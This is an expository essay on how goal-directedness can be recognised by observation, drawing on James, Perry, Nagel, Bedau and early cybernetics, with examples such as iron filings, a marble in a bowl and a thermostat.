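# Recognising goal-directed processes by observation: adaptation, co-adaptation and selective use of the environment

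## What it means to recognise a goal by observation

A process is goal-directed when it in some sense happens for the sake of an outcome, rather than merely leading to it. Iron filings near a magnet slide towards it and stay there. An acorn in good soil grows over decades into an oak. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan reported in *Instinct and Experience* (1912) that a young moorhen dived for the first time when a puppy rushed at it from the bank. An observer can see that each of these processes reaches a definite condition. It is harder to say whether the observer can tell that any of them happens for the sake of that condition without supposing that the filings, the tree or the bird pictures it in advance.

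Philosophers treat this question under the heading of teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Christian Wolff probably coined the term in 1728, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Teleology*, but the subject goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that virtually every object has a final cause, the end for which it exists. The final cause of an acorn is the grown oak. Matthew Tugby points out in *Teleology* (2024) that researchers in biology, medicine, psychology and technology still explain things by what they are for, and that many of them regard such explanations as indispensable. Students often learn, by contrast, that Descartes and other early modern thinkers drove final causes out of science.

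The terms "end state" and "tendency" can describe a process without settling whether it has a goal. An end state is the condition that a process reaches or keeps. A tendency is the regular movement of a process towards a later state. The filings have at least a tendency, and their end state is contact with the magnet.

Tugby responds to a traditional worry that goals would need backwards causation, in which a future event produces a present one. He points out that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and then there is no future cutting to be the cause. He concludes that statements about what a thing is for are at least partly about what it is capable of now.

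### Three marks

Writers on the subject return again and again to three features that an observer can look for.

Adaptation is the fit between a thing, or its behaviour, and its surroundings. In the lecture *Adaptiveness and Purposiveness* (1920), the naturalist J. Arthur Thomson described how the mole is adapted to tunnelling. Its short upright fur and lack of an external ear reduce friction, its hands are shaped like shovels, and hair protects its tiny eyes from rubbing.

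Co-adaptation means that the parts of a thing fit one another, so that each works only with the others. For example, the lungs load the blood with oxygen and the heart moves it, and neither is of use to the body without the other. In *Development and Purpose* (1927 edition), the sociologist and philosopher L. T. Hobhouse used this relation to define an organism as a system whose parts depend throughout their existence on one another's requirements. He also saw that this definition can be read either mechanically or teleologically, and so does not settle the main issue.

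Selective use of the environment means taking up, or responding to, those available inputs that serve the end state. A cow in a meadow eats the grass and leaves the buttercups. The philosopher W. R. Sorley found the same selectivity in every living cell. In "Purpose", one of the lectures in *Moral Values and the Idea of God* (1918), he observed that a living system takes in material, rejects waste, and so persists while any or all of its particles change. He thought that even the most mechanistic biologist could not describe this without referring to an end.

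Biologists also use "adaptation" for a trait that natural selection has produced, and the phrase "evolved adaptation" distinguishes that sense from the first. The difference matters to anyone who relies on observation. An observer with binoculars can see that an eagle's wings suit soaring. According to *Teleological Notions in Biology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling the wings naturally designed for soaring adds two claims, that soaring explains why some ancestral eagles reproduced more than others and that the present wings suit soaring better than the ancestral ones did. The second claim is historical, and fossils might support or refute it. A trait can also suit a task without having that history. Female turtles dig their nests with their flippers, and the digging helps to keep flippers in the population, yet it seems wrong to say that the flippers are designed for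 digging.

Thomson's lecture gives examples of all three marks, including organisms that select the environment that suits them, but he did not offer the marks as proof of purpose. He admired the fit between heart and lungs but did not think it amounted to a goal. He thought the smooth working of the organs should be called "adaptive" rather than "purposive", and he kept "purpose" for cases in which the organism as a whole works towards a result that is not immediate.

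### Three questions

What goal-directedness is, how people detect it, and what explains it are separate questions, but people often shift between them when discussing goals. In medicine, the corresponding questions are easy to separate. Measles is a viral infection, a doctor recognises it by the rash and fever, and the patient caught it from someone who was ill. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. Morton Beckner (1967) made a similar division in an older encyclopaedia article, also titled *Teleology*. He asked what criteria people use to identify purposive activity, what sort of system shows it, and whether it requires special concepts and explanations.

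The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel held that talk of goals reduces, in principle, to talk of ordinary mechanisms. Tugby argues against such reductions and grounds many cases of goal-directedness in the causal powers of things. The two could agree about which things are goal-directed, from thermostats to bees, and still disagree about what goal-directedness is, so more observation of those things would not settle the dispute.

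Natural selection bears on the third question. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, the biologist Francisco Ayala (1970) called it a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures and processes of organisms, while still defending teleological explanation as indispensable. If he is right, selection explains why such processes exist, but it does not follow that anyone knows how to identify them or what "end-directed" means when applied to them.

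The work of the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry shows how easily the first two questions can be confused. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), he wanted to study purpose as an objective phenomenon, but he provisionally defined a purposive action as one determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. An observer using that definition has to establish that the agent has an expectation before establishing that it has a purpose, and it is hard to see how to do this for an oak tree. In 1921 Perry published a behaviouristic account, which Beckner lists among the attempts to define purposive action by behaviour alone.

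Some apparent disputes about the facts also belong to the first question. Thomson called it a confusion of thought to speak of purpose as actuating a torpedo. Beckner described a pilot who watches a rocket keep coming despite every evasive manoeuvre, and held that the pilot would rightly have no doubt that the rocket's movements are goal-directed, or about what the goal is. Neither writer is wrong about how guided weapons behave. Thomson used "purpose" to mean intention, endeavour and the anticipation of an end, whereas Beckner was discussing definitions that leave out consciousness.

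### What a mark can prove

A necessary condition of goal-directedness is a feature that every goal-directed process has. A sufficient condition is a feature that only goal-directed processes have, so its presence guarantees a goal. Evidence is weaker, because it makes a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but a burst pipe can also wet a pavement.

A mark is not sufficient for goal-directedness if even one process has it without having a goal, and it is not necessary if even one goal-directed process lacks it. The psychologist E. C. Tolman required purposive activity to show "docility", meaning some improvement over successive trials. Beckner argued that docility is not necessary, because any ability that an animal learns could, in principle, have been innate and would be no less purposive. A mark that is neither sufficient nor necessary may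 still be good evidence of a goal, if goal-directed processes have it much more often than others do.

Rivers are the standard counterexample to proposed sufficient conditions for having a goal. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite suggested "persistence toward the goal under varying conditions" as a behavioural criterion. A river gets round obstacles and reaches the sea, but hardly anyone would say that reaching the sea is its goal. Thomson, considering the same case in 1920, noted that a stream sweeps some obstacles away, undermines others and will run underground if it must, but refused to call it an agent because it has no alternative in anything it does. Beckner concluded that the behavioural criteria on offer looked necessary but not sufficient. He reported a common remedy, adopted in different versions by Braithwaite, Nagel and the theorist George Sommerhoff, which counts activity as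 purposive only when it results from relatively independent processes that fit together to produce the end state. A river's direction is not independent of the lay of the land, so its flow to the sea does not count as purposive.

The remedy adds a condition on how the system works inside, so an observer can no longer judge from behaviour alone. The river is also a counterexample only for someone who already agrees that rivers have no goals. Someone who holds Aristotle's view, on which even rocks have an end of some kind, would not be persuaded. Every argument of this sort depends on both sides agreeing about which cases are clear.

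Recognising a goal by observation also risks circularity, because an observer who looks for persistence towards a goal, or for inputs that serve an end state, seems to need to know the goal first. Beckner did not think this was a serious problem. Behaviour that looks persistent suggests a goal, and the observer then varies the conditions to see whether the behaviour adjusts to them. If it does not, the first guess was probably wrong, and another end state may fit better.

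How far this checking can go depends on what the observer can do. An observer who watches a single run learns little more than that an end state came about. Thomson imagined a crofter who, year after year, lays the stones from his field in a long line. A neighbour would infer that he is putting them where they are least in the way. When the crofter later digs a trench beside the line and starts to lay the biggest blocks in it, the neighbour can see that he is building a wall. The crofter may not have had the wall in mind when he began.

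Watching a process run many times separates a tendency from an accident. Chicks break out of the egg with an "egg-tooth", a hard thickening at the tip of the bill that usually drops off a few days later. The anatomist Franz Keibel, whose work Thomson describes, found that the muscle that drives the blow is much enlarged for some time before hatching and shows nothing unusual on the tenth day after it. Each chick hatches only once, so the evidence has to come from many chicks. Together they show a regular fit between egg-tooth, muscle and shell, but not what a chick would do if the shell were unusual.

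To tell a goal from a fixed routine, the observer has to change the system's surroundings and see what it does. The psychologists John B. Watson and Karl Lashley had brooding terns carried by ship, in hooded cages, more than four hundred miles from their nesting island. Released out of sight of land, the birds set off for home at once against a head wind, and some of them arrived. An observer who had only seen terns fly back from their usual fishing grounds could attribute the return to a fixed routine, but that explanation is much less plausible for birds released in the middle of the sea. The experiment is good evidence of persistence, which means that a system returns to its course towards an end state after something has pushed it off. Thomson acknowledged that how the terns found their way remained unknown.

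### Goals of systems and functions of parts

A thermostat illustrates the difference between a goal and a function, which ordinary speech mixes up. On Tugby's account, the thermostat as a whole is arguably a goal-directed system, whereas the bimetallic strip inside it has the function of gauging the temperature. A goal belongs to a system, while a function belongs to something that makes a contribution. A knife, for example, has the function of cutting but has no goal.

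Beckner distinguished functional from purposive activities by what makes each description true. Excretion is a function of the kidney because of its role in the economy of the organism, whereas an activity is purposive because of the way something controls it. An activity can be both or only one. Mammals regulate their temperature by processes that adjust to one another and to a disturbance, so temperature regulation is both functional and purposive. Beckner thought the excretion of urine was only functional. A male moth finds a female by following her scent. If someone puts that scent on a surface covered with insecticide, the moth's flight towards it is still purposive, but it kills the moth and performs no function on that occasion.

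Functions are hard to define exactly. Nagel proposed that "a function of the kidney is the excretion of urine" means only that the kidney is a necessary condition of excretion, or a necessary and sufficient one. Beckner objected that a man whose kidneys have failed can excrete urine with the help of a machine, yet excretion is still the function of his kidneys. Weakening the relation to "contributes to" lets in too much, because the ground contributes to holding up the rocks and nobody thinks that this is its function. Beckner therefore required the contribution to serve either the purpose for which someone designed an artefact or the maintenance of a species. Tugby instead holds that functions depend on goals, so a part has a function when it contributes to a goal of the system.

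The choice between Tugby's and Beckner's views affects what the second mark, co-adaptation, can establish. Co-adaptation is a relation among parts, and an observer who finds it has good reason to talk about functions. On Tugby's view functions imply a goal, but on Beckner's they need not, so a body full of well-matched organs might contain many functional processes that are not themselves goal-directed.

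### Ends without foresight

The clearest goals are those that people have in mind when they act. One could therefore call a process goal-directed when a representation of an end guides it, meaning an inner state that stands for a future outcome and helps to bring the act about. Thomson found that this criterion becomes harder to apply, and eventually fails, as animals become less like us. People know their own purposes directly and can ask others about theirs. When a dog hides a bone in an odd place, we infer a purpose because something must connect its acts and because its mind and brain resemble ours. That resemblance is weaker in birds and ants, and almost gone in the starfish, which overcomes a sea-urchin in a long series of difficult operations but has no nerve-ganglia, let alone a brain. Many digger-wasps make elaborate preparations for offspring that they will not live to see.

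Goals are harder still to recognise in plants. The orchid has gum at the base of its pollen-masses, and the fibres that carry them bend on their way through the air. In the lecture *The Teleology of Finite Consciousness* (1912), the idealist philosopher Bernard Bosanquet could not imagine that the plant had learned any of this from whatever dim feelings it may have. He added that human reason could not teach a person to swallow either. He used the phrase "teleology below consciousness" for results of the same general type as those of planning, but with no planner in the organism.

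If a goal requires a representation, an observer of the orchid must either deny that anything about it is goal-directed or credit it with a mind. Hobhouse came close to the second option. He thought that a teleological process implies mental activity, so an observer with external evidence that the outcome directs a process must infer purpose. With criteria that don't require foresight, an observer can describe what the orchid or the starfish does, and compare it with rivers and dogs, before deciding which of them has a mind.

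Sorley gave the fullest early statement of what such a description would involve. In his account, a system is purposive if a full description of its behaviour must mention the end it tends to bring about as well as its antecedents. The system may consciously intend that end, or the observer may have to infer it from how the organism works. Sorley counts both the vital processes of a plant and the deliberate plans of a man as purposive. The idea of the future outcome must exist somewhere, but in the plant's case it need exist only in the investigator's mind.

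Sorley was not happy with the result. Everyone is acquainted with conscious purpose, and mechanism is easy to understand because its ideas are simple. Unconscious purpose sits between them, and Sorley called it "hypothetical or at best obscure" because it is defined negatively, as purpose without the idea that is always present in the purpose people know. He considered three things the phrase might mean. The first is aimless striving, but striving in no particular direction is not purpose. The second is a random struggle to get away from something unpleasant. If such a struggle reaches a useful end more often than it would by chance, outside forces such as natural selection are responsible, and the explanation is mechanical unless those forces have purposes of their own. The third is an impulse that takes one direction rather than another with no idea of where it leads. That would be purpose,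 but something inside the organism must fix the direction, and Sorley could not find out what. He argued that it could not be self-preservation, which fails to account for growth. He proposed instead a conscious purpose in the universe as a whole, which he did not claim to be able to demonstrate.

Much of the difficulty comes from Sorley's premise that physical causes cannot explain a purposive process. The accounts that Beckner surveyed half a century later deny this. On those accounts, purposive activity needs only a special organisation of ordinary causal processes, and this organisation would be the inner ground that Sorley was looking for. He might well have replied that this is still mechanism. Either way, his objection concerns what unconscious purpose is and does not affect his claim that an observer can infer an end from the way an organism works. That claim has to be tested on particular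 cases.

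## The magnet and the iron filings

Hardly anyone now thinks that iron filings have a goal, although their movement towards a magnet looks in some ways like pursuit. In *The Principles of Psychology*, William James (1890) used them to show what this movement lacks. Filings on a table fly through the air to a nearby magnet and stick to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings stay pressed against the card and never move round its edge to touch the magnet.

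Romeo also moves towards Juliet in a straight line if nothing is in the way. If a wall is between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accidents, while Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path indefinitely.

James made the same contrast with a pail of water. Air bubbles in the pail rise to the surface. Under an upside-down jar full of water, they collect at the closed end and stay there, although going back down to the rim would free them. A frog under the jar also swims straight up at first, but when it meets the glass, it explores until it finds its way down under the rim and up to the air.

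To reach its end state, the frog has to move away from it for a while, which the bubbles never do. A bubble can still get past some obstacles. If it rises against a tilted sheet of glass, it slides along the underside and escapes at the upper edge, because the whole route leads upwards. The jar is a better test because its only way out begins with a descent. An observer who saw only the tilted glass might think that the bubble had found a way round.

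James's criterion of mind was the pursuit of future ends with a choice of means. In his explanation, the idea of the end helps to determine what the agent does, but some of the evidence he reported makes this hard to accept in every case. The physiologist Goltz removed the cerebral hemispheres from frogs and found that they would often still escape from under a glass bell. When an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off, and if that foot is missing the frog will often use the left. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would only have moved the stump, much as a trigger fires only its own barrel. James noted that the stump does sometimes just wave in the air. He cited these arguments to show which test physiologists were using, and left open whether they had drawn the right conclusion. An observer can see that the headless frog varies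 its means but would have to infer that it has any idea of a clean knee, and one can doubt that inference.

### Why a tendency is not a purpose

The filings have a tendency to end up on the magnet. In his 1917 article, Perry asked whether a tendency could ever amount to a purpose, and began with an argument that it could. A body falling from rest obeys the law *v* = *gt*, where *v* is its speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. We can use this law to calculate a later speed from an earlier one, or an earlier speed from a later one. It can therefore seem that the future determines the present as much as the past does, and that purpose is just causation read backwards.

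Perry replied that *t* is the time since the body began to fall. Its present speed depends on how long it has been falling, and would be the same if the fall ended now. We can infer the past from the present speed only because the past produced that speed.

Perry thought that people speak of a tendency when a later stage of a process is remarkable compared with the earlier ones. For example, a moving body slows down and comes to rest, cooling water turns to ice, and, according to the second law of thermodynamics, the energy of the universe gradually spreads out as heat until it can do no more work. These final states differ in kind from what went before, but they play no special part in determining the process. Suppose that a body loses two metres per second of speed every second, so that its speed falls from six to four, then to two and then to zero. The same rule takes it from four to two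 and from two to zero, so there is no more reason to say that the body slows down for the sake of being at rest than for the sake of moving at two metres per second.

The same is true of a filing. We are interested in its contact with the magnet, but the pull on the filing at any moment depends on its position at that moment.

Perry held that an event happens for the sake of a result only if its leading to that result helps explain why it happens. The spread of heat would be purposive only if each change of energy happened at least partly because it was a step towards general dissipation. He applied the same standard to living things. Growth tends towards death as well as maturity, and few people would call death its purpose. If growth has a purpose, something besides its tendency towards a result must make it purposive.

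Some results seem too fitting to be mere tendencies. For example, a storm arose soon after the Spanish Armada sailed, and this coincidence did a good deal to protect English liberties. Perry pointed out that if coincidences happen, some will be remarkable. A coincidence that known laws do not explain may have a purpose behind it, but we have no reason to believe so without some further fact about how the event came about.

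Other writers looked for purpose in an outside cause that helps a tendency. Perry cited a 1914 article by W. H. Sheldon, which used this relation to define value. A cause that furthers a tendency would be "for" it, and one that hinders it would be "against" it. Perry answered that this relation is just as common among lifeless things, as when the slope of the land favours a river's flow to the sea. If a favourable cause is independent of the tendency, its help is a coincidence. If it regularly works together with the tendency, it is one of the tendency's causes, and one might as well say that the mass of the earth favours the fall of a stone. We call a cause favourable because we are interested in the effect, and then imagine that the cause is interested too. Tilting the table towards the magnet would help the filings reach it without giving the table a purpose.

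### Iron, brass and the three marks

The magnet and its filings show almost no co-adaptation. Breaking a bar magnet in half makes two magnets, and brushing away half of the filings doesn't stop the rest from clinging. The filings hang from one another in chains, so the outer ones depend on the inner ones, but the inner ones would stick just as well without the outer ones.

The filings are adapted to their surroundings only in a loose sense: they settle into a pattern that matches the magnetic field, as sand fits a bucket. Perry used "adaptation" more strictly, for responses that vary with the surroundings to produce a constant result. The filings are not adapted by that standard, because they do nothing different when the card is in the way, and the result changes.

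Selective use is the most interesting of the three marks here, because a magnet attracts iron but not brass. Its field magnetises iron strongly and brass hardly at all. This response is selective, but selective use also requires that the chosen input serve the end state.

This requirement is empty if the observer describes the end state as "iron on the magnet", because attracting iron then serves that end state by definition. An acid that dissolves zinc but not gold would likewise be using the zinc to reach a state in which the zinc has dissolved. The observer must be able to describe the end state without mentioning the response. This is easy with the cow in the meadow, since eating grass keeps the cow alive and being alive is not the same as eating grass.

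The magnet's most plausible end state of this kind is staying magnetised. People store horseshoe magnets with an iron bar, called a keeper, across the poles, which helps the magnets keep their strength. The magnet's own attraction holds the bar in place. A brass bar would neither stick nor help. So the magnet responds to an input that helps keep it magnetised and does not respond to one that doesn't. If the magnet has no goal, selective use as defined so far is not a sufficient criterion for goal-directedness.

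One could also require that the response depend on need. Perry quoted the physiologist R. S. Lillie, who observed that animals search harder for food when they have less of it. A weakened magnet pulls less hard on its keeper, just when the keeper would be most useful. An observer could check for this difference, but the requirement may be too strict, because an animal that ate at the same rate whether hungry or full would still be making use of its food.

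Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, offers a different condition, based on what is good for the system. Water sustains a plant, and a continual flow of water also sustains the vortex in a draining bath. Bedau holds that water is good only for the plant, because the plant has interests and can be better or worse off, while the vortex cannot. By the same reasoning, the iron bar preserves the magnet without doing it any good. Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and vortices do not would require a theory of value. An observer cannot detect this difference just by recording what each takes in.

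### Plasticity and persistence

Twentieth-century philosophers stated James's contrast between a fixed path and a fixed end more precisely. Braithwaite had a concept of plasticity by 1947, and Daniel Kodaj builds on it to define goal-directedness in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*. Braithwaite's behavioural criterion, which a river meets, covers two abilities that Nagel defined separately. As Bedau reports Nagel's definitions, a system is plastic with respect to a goal if it can reach that goal by alternative paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, it can adjust its behaviour when something inside or outside it threatens to stop it from reaching the goal.

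Nagel's main example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. The level is plastic because it returns to 90 per cent from above and below, and persistent because these changes offset the disturbance.

An observer can try both tests on a single filing. If she releases it to the left of the magnet, then to the right and then above, it reaches the magnet each time. It is therefore plastic with respect to touching the magnet, but only within a limited range, because friction holds it in place at greater distances. She has to describe the end state broadly, because the filing sticks to a different spot when released on the left than on the right. From any one starting point, in unchanged surroundings, the filing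 has only one path, but it still passes because Nagel asked for alternative paths *or* different starting points.

To test for persistence, she can blow the filing sideways as it moves towards the magnet. If she blows gently, the filing still arrives. But the puff only gives the filing a new position and speed, and the magnet then attracts it as before, so this adds little to the test with different starting points. The card is a more demanding test, and the filing fails it.

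Failing to overcome one obstacle does not rule out persistence, because Nagel's definition allows for limits. Even the frog would drown in a sealed jar. By this definition, the filing and the frog differ in degree, according to the range of disturbances each can overcome, whereas James thought they differed in kind.

### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl has more of both properties than a filing. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and after a push it rolls back. A pendulum slowed by air resistance comes to rest at its lowest point from any starting angle, and does so again after a gust of wind. Nearly everything that settles into a steady state has both properties, which Bedau calls the equilibrium problem. Nagel himself accepted that they apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

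Nagel refused to say that marbles and pendulums have goals, because a concept that applied to nearly every process would not distinguish anything. Tugby, in *Teleology*, disagrees with so narrow a use and thinks that the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be goal-directed. Bedau also objects to such a broad concept, because it misdescribes malfunction. If a damaged body held its temperature steadily at 40 degrees, it would be plastic and persistent with respect to 40 degrees, so we would have to call that its goal, even though the body is failing to reach the right temperature.

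Another proposal is that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau replies that there are surely undiscovered forms of life whose goals interest nobody. A marble also does not acquire a goal when someone cares whether it rolls back.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's own solution was his version of Sommerhoff's independence requirement, which also excludes rivers. A system's governing variables are independent if, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this requirement "somewhat obscure", but explains that it is meant to exclude processes, such as the marble's, that follow from simple physical law.

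A pendulum illustrates Nagel's point. If its bob has mass *m* and hangs at an angle *θ* from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of *mg* sin *θ*. The displacement fixes the restoring force, so the two cannot vary independently. No comparable law connects the amount of water an animal drinks with the rate at which its kidneys work, so the kidneys could have responded differently or not at all.

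It is less clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau finds counterexamples to each version he considers. If any two will do, a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature qualifies, because temperature and gravity vary independently. Requiring two independent *restoring* forces excludes this pendulum but admits one with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, since gravity and the magnet both pull the bob back. Adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Requiring the restoring forces to work together would wrongly exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood but not to each other.

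Requiring the restoring forces to be independent of the *disturbing* ones instead would exclude every pendulum, but also most systems that do have goals. A system that works well is persistent because it matches its response to the disturbance.

Nagel revised the condition in 1977, in reply to criticism by the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. The revised condition requires the variables to be independent except for any connection that the system itself creates. His example was the Watt governor, a device with two weighted arms that swing outwards as a steam engine speeds up and reduce its supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed. The relationship between the two therefore comes from the way the machine is put together.

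Bedau objects that the same is true of the marble. If someone shatters the bowl, the marble no longer rolls back, so the balance between push and return also depended on how the system was put together. Nagel could answer that the detached governor still has arms that can spread, whereas a shattered bowl leaves nothing that could respond to the marble. He would then be requiring two parts that can vary independently until something connects them. That requirement excludes the marble, but it seems to admit a heavy lid on a boiling pot. The lid rises when the pressure is high, lets out steam and falls again, so the pressure stays roughly constant. Away from the pot, the lid can be at any height whatever the water is doing. Yet few people would say that the pot and lid have the goal of keeping the pressure steady.

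Making the causal connection more complicated does not make a process goal-directed either. Bedau describes a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the band. These causes are very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

The condition also depends on which connections count as laws of nature. Patrick Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, explains that Nagel meant the laws known at the time, and considered this an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel had pointed out in 1961 that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that later physicists reclassified them. Two observers could therefore agree about everything a system did and still disagree about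 whether it was goal-directed, because one of them knew more physics. Okasha criticises Nagel in another context for confusing what makes a thing goal-directed with how people can tell, and the criticism seems fair here too. It would be odd if a discovery in physics could change whether a kidney's activity has a goal, rather than only what we believe about it.

Bedau concludes that a system's movement can never settle whether it has a goal, and that marbles and pendulums lack goals because nothing benefits from what they do. He imagines a creature that balances using an organ in which a marble-like object rolls in a bowl-like one. The marble moves exactly as it would in a bowl on a table, but now it contributes to a goal. Being part of a larger system is not enough, since a solar system can contain many simple equilibrium systems without having a goal. Bedau claims only that benefit is a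 necessary condition for having a goal, and he allows that in some cases a benefit that a person merely intends or expects may satisfy it.

The example is not enough to support Bedau's argument. The creature already has the goal of keeping its balance, and the marble acquires a function by helping it do so. It does not follow that the marble and bowl now form a system with its own goal. But Bedau is right that no experiment on the marble and bowl alone would reveal the marble's function.

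Nagel's two tests, as he applied them, also miss a behavioural difference between the marble and the kidneys. Perry distinguished a tendency to reach equilibrium from a tendency to maintain it. A candle flame bent by a gust straightens when the gust stops, but it does nothing to counteract the wind while it blows. A body at rest would tend to maintain its rest only if it had an additional mechanism that restored it whenever something moved it. The evidence for such a mechanism would be compensation, meaning that its action regularly matched the disturbance. Okasha's summary of persistence includes such internal adjustments, and on that stricter reading the marble is not persistent.

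An observer can look for the difference by keeping the disturbance going. While a steady wind blows, a pendulum hangs at an angle and a marble stays partway up the side of its bowl. James's filings stay against the card until someone takes the card away.

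## The thermostat that holds a temperature

In a heated room, an observer can measure the difference between settling into a steady state and compensating for a disturbance. Suppose a room loses 0.1 kW of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, and an electric heater supplies a constant 1 kW. The room warms until it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, at ten degrees above the outside temperature. If it is 10°C outside, the room settles at 20°C.

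If someone opens a window for a minute, the room cools and then returns to 20°C. It also reaches 20°C whether it starts cold or hot, so it is plastic and persistent, like a marble in a bowl. But if the outside temperature falls to 0°C and remains there, the room at 20°C loses 2 kW while still receiving only 1 kW. It cools to 10°C, where it loses only 1 kW, and stays at that temperature.

Now suppose the room has a thermostat set to 20°C and a heater that can give up to 3 kW. When it is 10°C outside, the heater gives 1 kW. When the outside temperature falls to 0°C, the room begins to cool, the thermostat raises the heat to 2 kW, and the room stays at 20°C. Most household thermostats do this by switching the heater on and off, so a 3 kW heater would run for a third of the time on the milder day and two thirds on the colder one.

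Once the temperature is steady, each room gains as much heat as it loses. The room with the fixed heater reaches this balance by getting colder, while in the other room the thermostat changes the heater's output.

### Perry's compensatory adjustment

Perry called this kind of response "compensatory adjustment". An ordinary clock runs down without making any such adjustment. It would tend to maintain its state only if it had a mechanism that wound the mainspring whenever the tension ran out.

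He wrote the relation as *E* + *R* = *C*, where *E* is the effect of the surroundings on the system, *R* is the effect of the system's response, and *C* is the result, which is zero when the response exactly cancels the disturbance. (For growth, the result is the next stage in an orderly series.) If we count heat gained as positive, then for the room at 20°C, *E* is −1 kW and *R* is +1 kW on the milder day, and *E* is −2 kW and *R* is +2 kW on the colder day, so both sums are zero. With the fixed heater, *R* is still +1 kW on the colder day, so the sum is −1 kW and the room cools.

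Perry also required the disturbance to vary independently of the system, as the weather does. The system must also hold a reserve of energy that the disturbance releases. A cold draught sets off the heating, but the heat comes from fuel or the mains.

People had often cited the candle flame as a lifeless thing that maintains itself, because it keeps its shape while the material in it changes. Perry rejected the example because the flame does nothing to counteract a gust. He said the same of the whirlpool, and compared both with a body moving at a uniform velocity. Another body may speed it up, and it moves uniformly again once that body has gone, but it has done nothing to resist. The room with the fixed heater belongs with these cases.

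He accepted the thermostat and the governor of a steam engine as apparently genuine. The governor keeps the steam supply low while the load on the engine is light. According to Perry, a house with a thermostat is also "adapted" to its surroundings with respect to temperature, provided the heating can cope with the usual changes. In the example, the 3 kW heater can cope until the outside temperature falls to −10°C.

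### Purpose as negative feedback

Twenty-six years after Perry's article, the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow made error correction central to a general account of purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They proposed studying animals and machines in the same way, by comparing their inputs with their outputs and setting aside their internal structure. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

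Rosenblueth and colleagues took the idea of purpose from voluntary action. When we lift a glass of water to drink, we choose the purpose, not the contractions of particular muscles. They called behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy, and counted active behaviour as purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A clock is not purposeful, although its maker had a purpose, because its movement has no particular final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, since someone can fire it at random, but a torpedo that seeks its target is.

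"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where what the object does at any moment depends on its margin of error, the difference between its present state and the goal. The paper does not discuss thermostats, but the definition fits them well. For a thermostat set to 20°C, the error is the difference between 20°C and the room's temperature, and the heater's output depends on it.

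How well a system holds its end state depends on how strongly it responds to the error. Suppose a heater gives 1 kW when the room is at 20°C and adds 0.1 kW for every degree below that. When it is 0°C outside, the room settles at 15°C. If the heater instead adds 1 kW for every degree, the room settles at about 19.1°C. If it adds nothing, it is a fixed heater and the room settles at 10°C. There are therefore many intermediate cases between settling into an equilibrium and maintaining one. Perry's formula with *C* equal to zero describes complete compensation.

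A strong response can also cause trouble if it comes too late. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that follows a moving light, overshoots, corrects itself too far the other way and swings more and more widely until it misses. Damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, has a very similar effect. When a patient with this damage carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. An observer should therefore not expect a goal-directed system always to come to rest at its end state.

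The paper is less clear about whether every purpose requires feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but also describes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct. To reconcile the two statements, Nahas (2025) suggests in *Organisms as Agents* that a signal from the goal sets off every purposeful act, but further signals correct only some acts while they are under way.

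Critics also disagree about whether feedback is a feature of behaviour. Bedau classes the 1943 paper with accounts that rely on a system's internal causes, whereas Nahas stresses that the paper defines feedback by inputs and outputs alone. In practice, an experimenter can learn a good deal without opening a thermostat's case. If she warms the thermostat with her hand and the heater goes off, she has learned that the heater responds to the temperature there.

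### Taylor's roulette wheel

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every definition in the paper by Rosenblueth and his co-authors. They counted any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Taylor noted that, by this definition, an object that stands still while other things move around it is behaving. He also pointed out that they never defined "correlation", a word that ordinarily covers any mutual relation between two things.

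He then used their own examples against them, as Nahas reports. By their definition, a roulette wheel would become purposeful if someone added a weight to it, and so would a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Day, because each would reach a final condition that stands in a definite relation to something else.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They dropped the requirement that the object supply its own energy, and accepted the weighted wheel and the compass needle as passive examples of purpose. They still insisted that an observer must be able to recognise a purpose "from the nature of the act", without studying what kind of thing is acting. They gave the example of a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism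 is steering.

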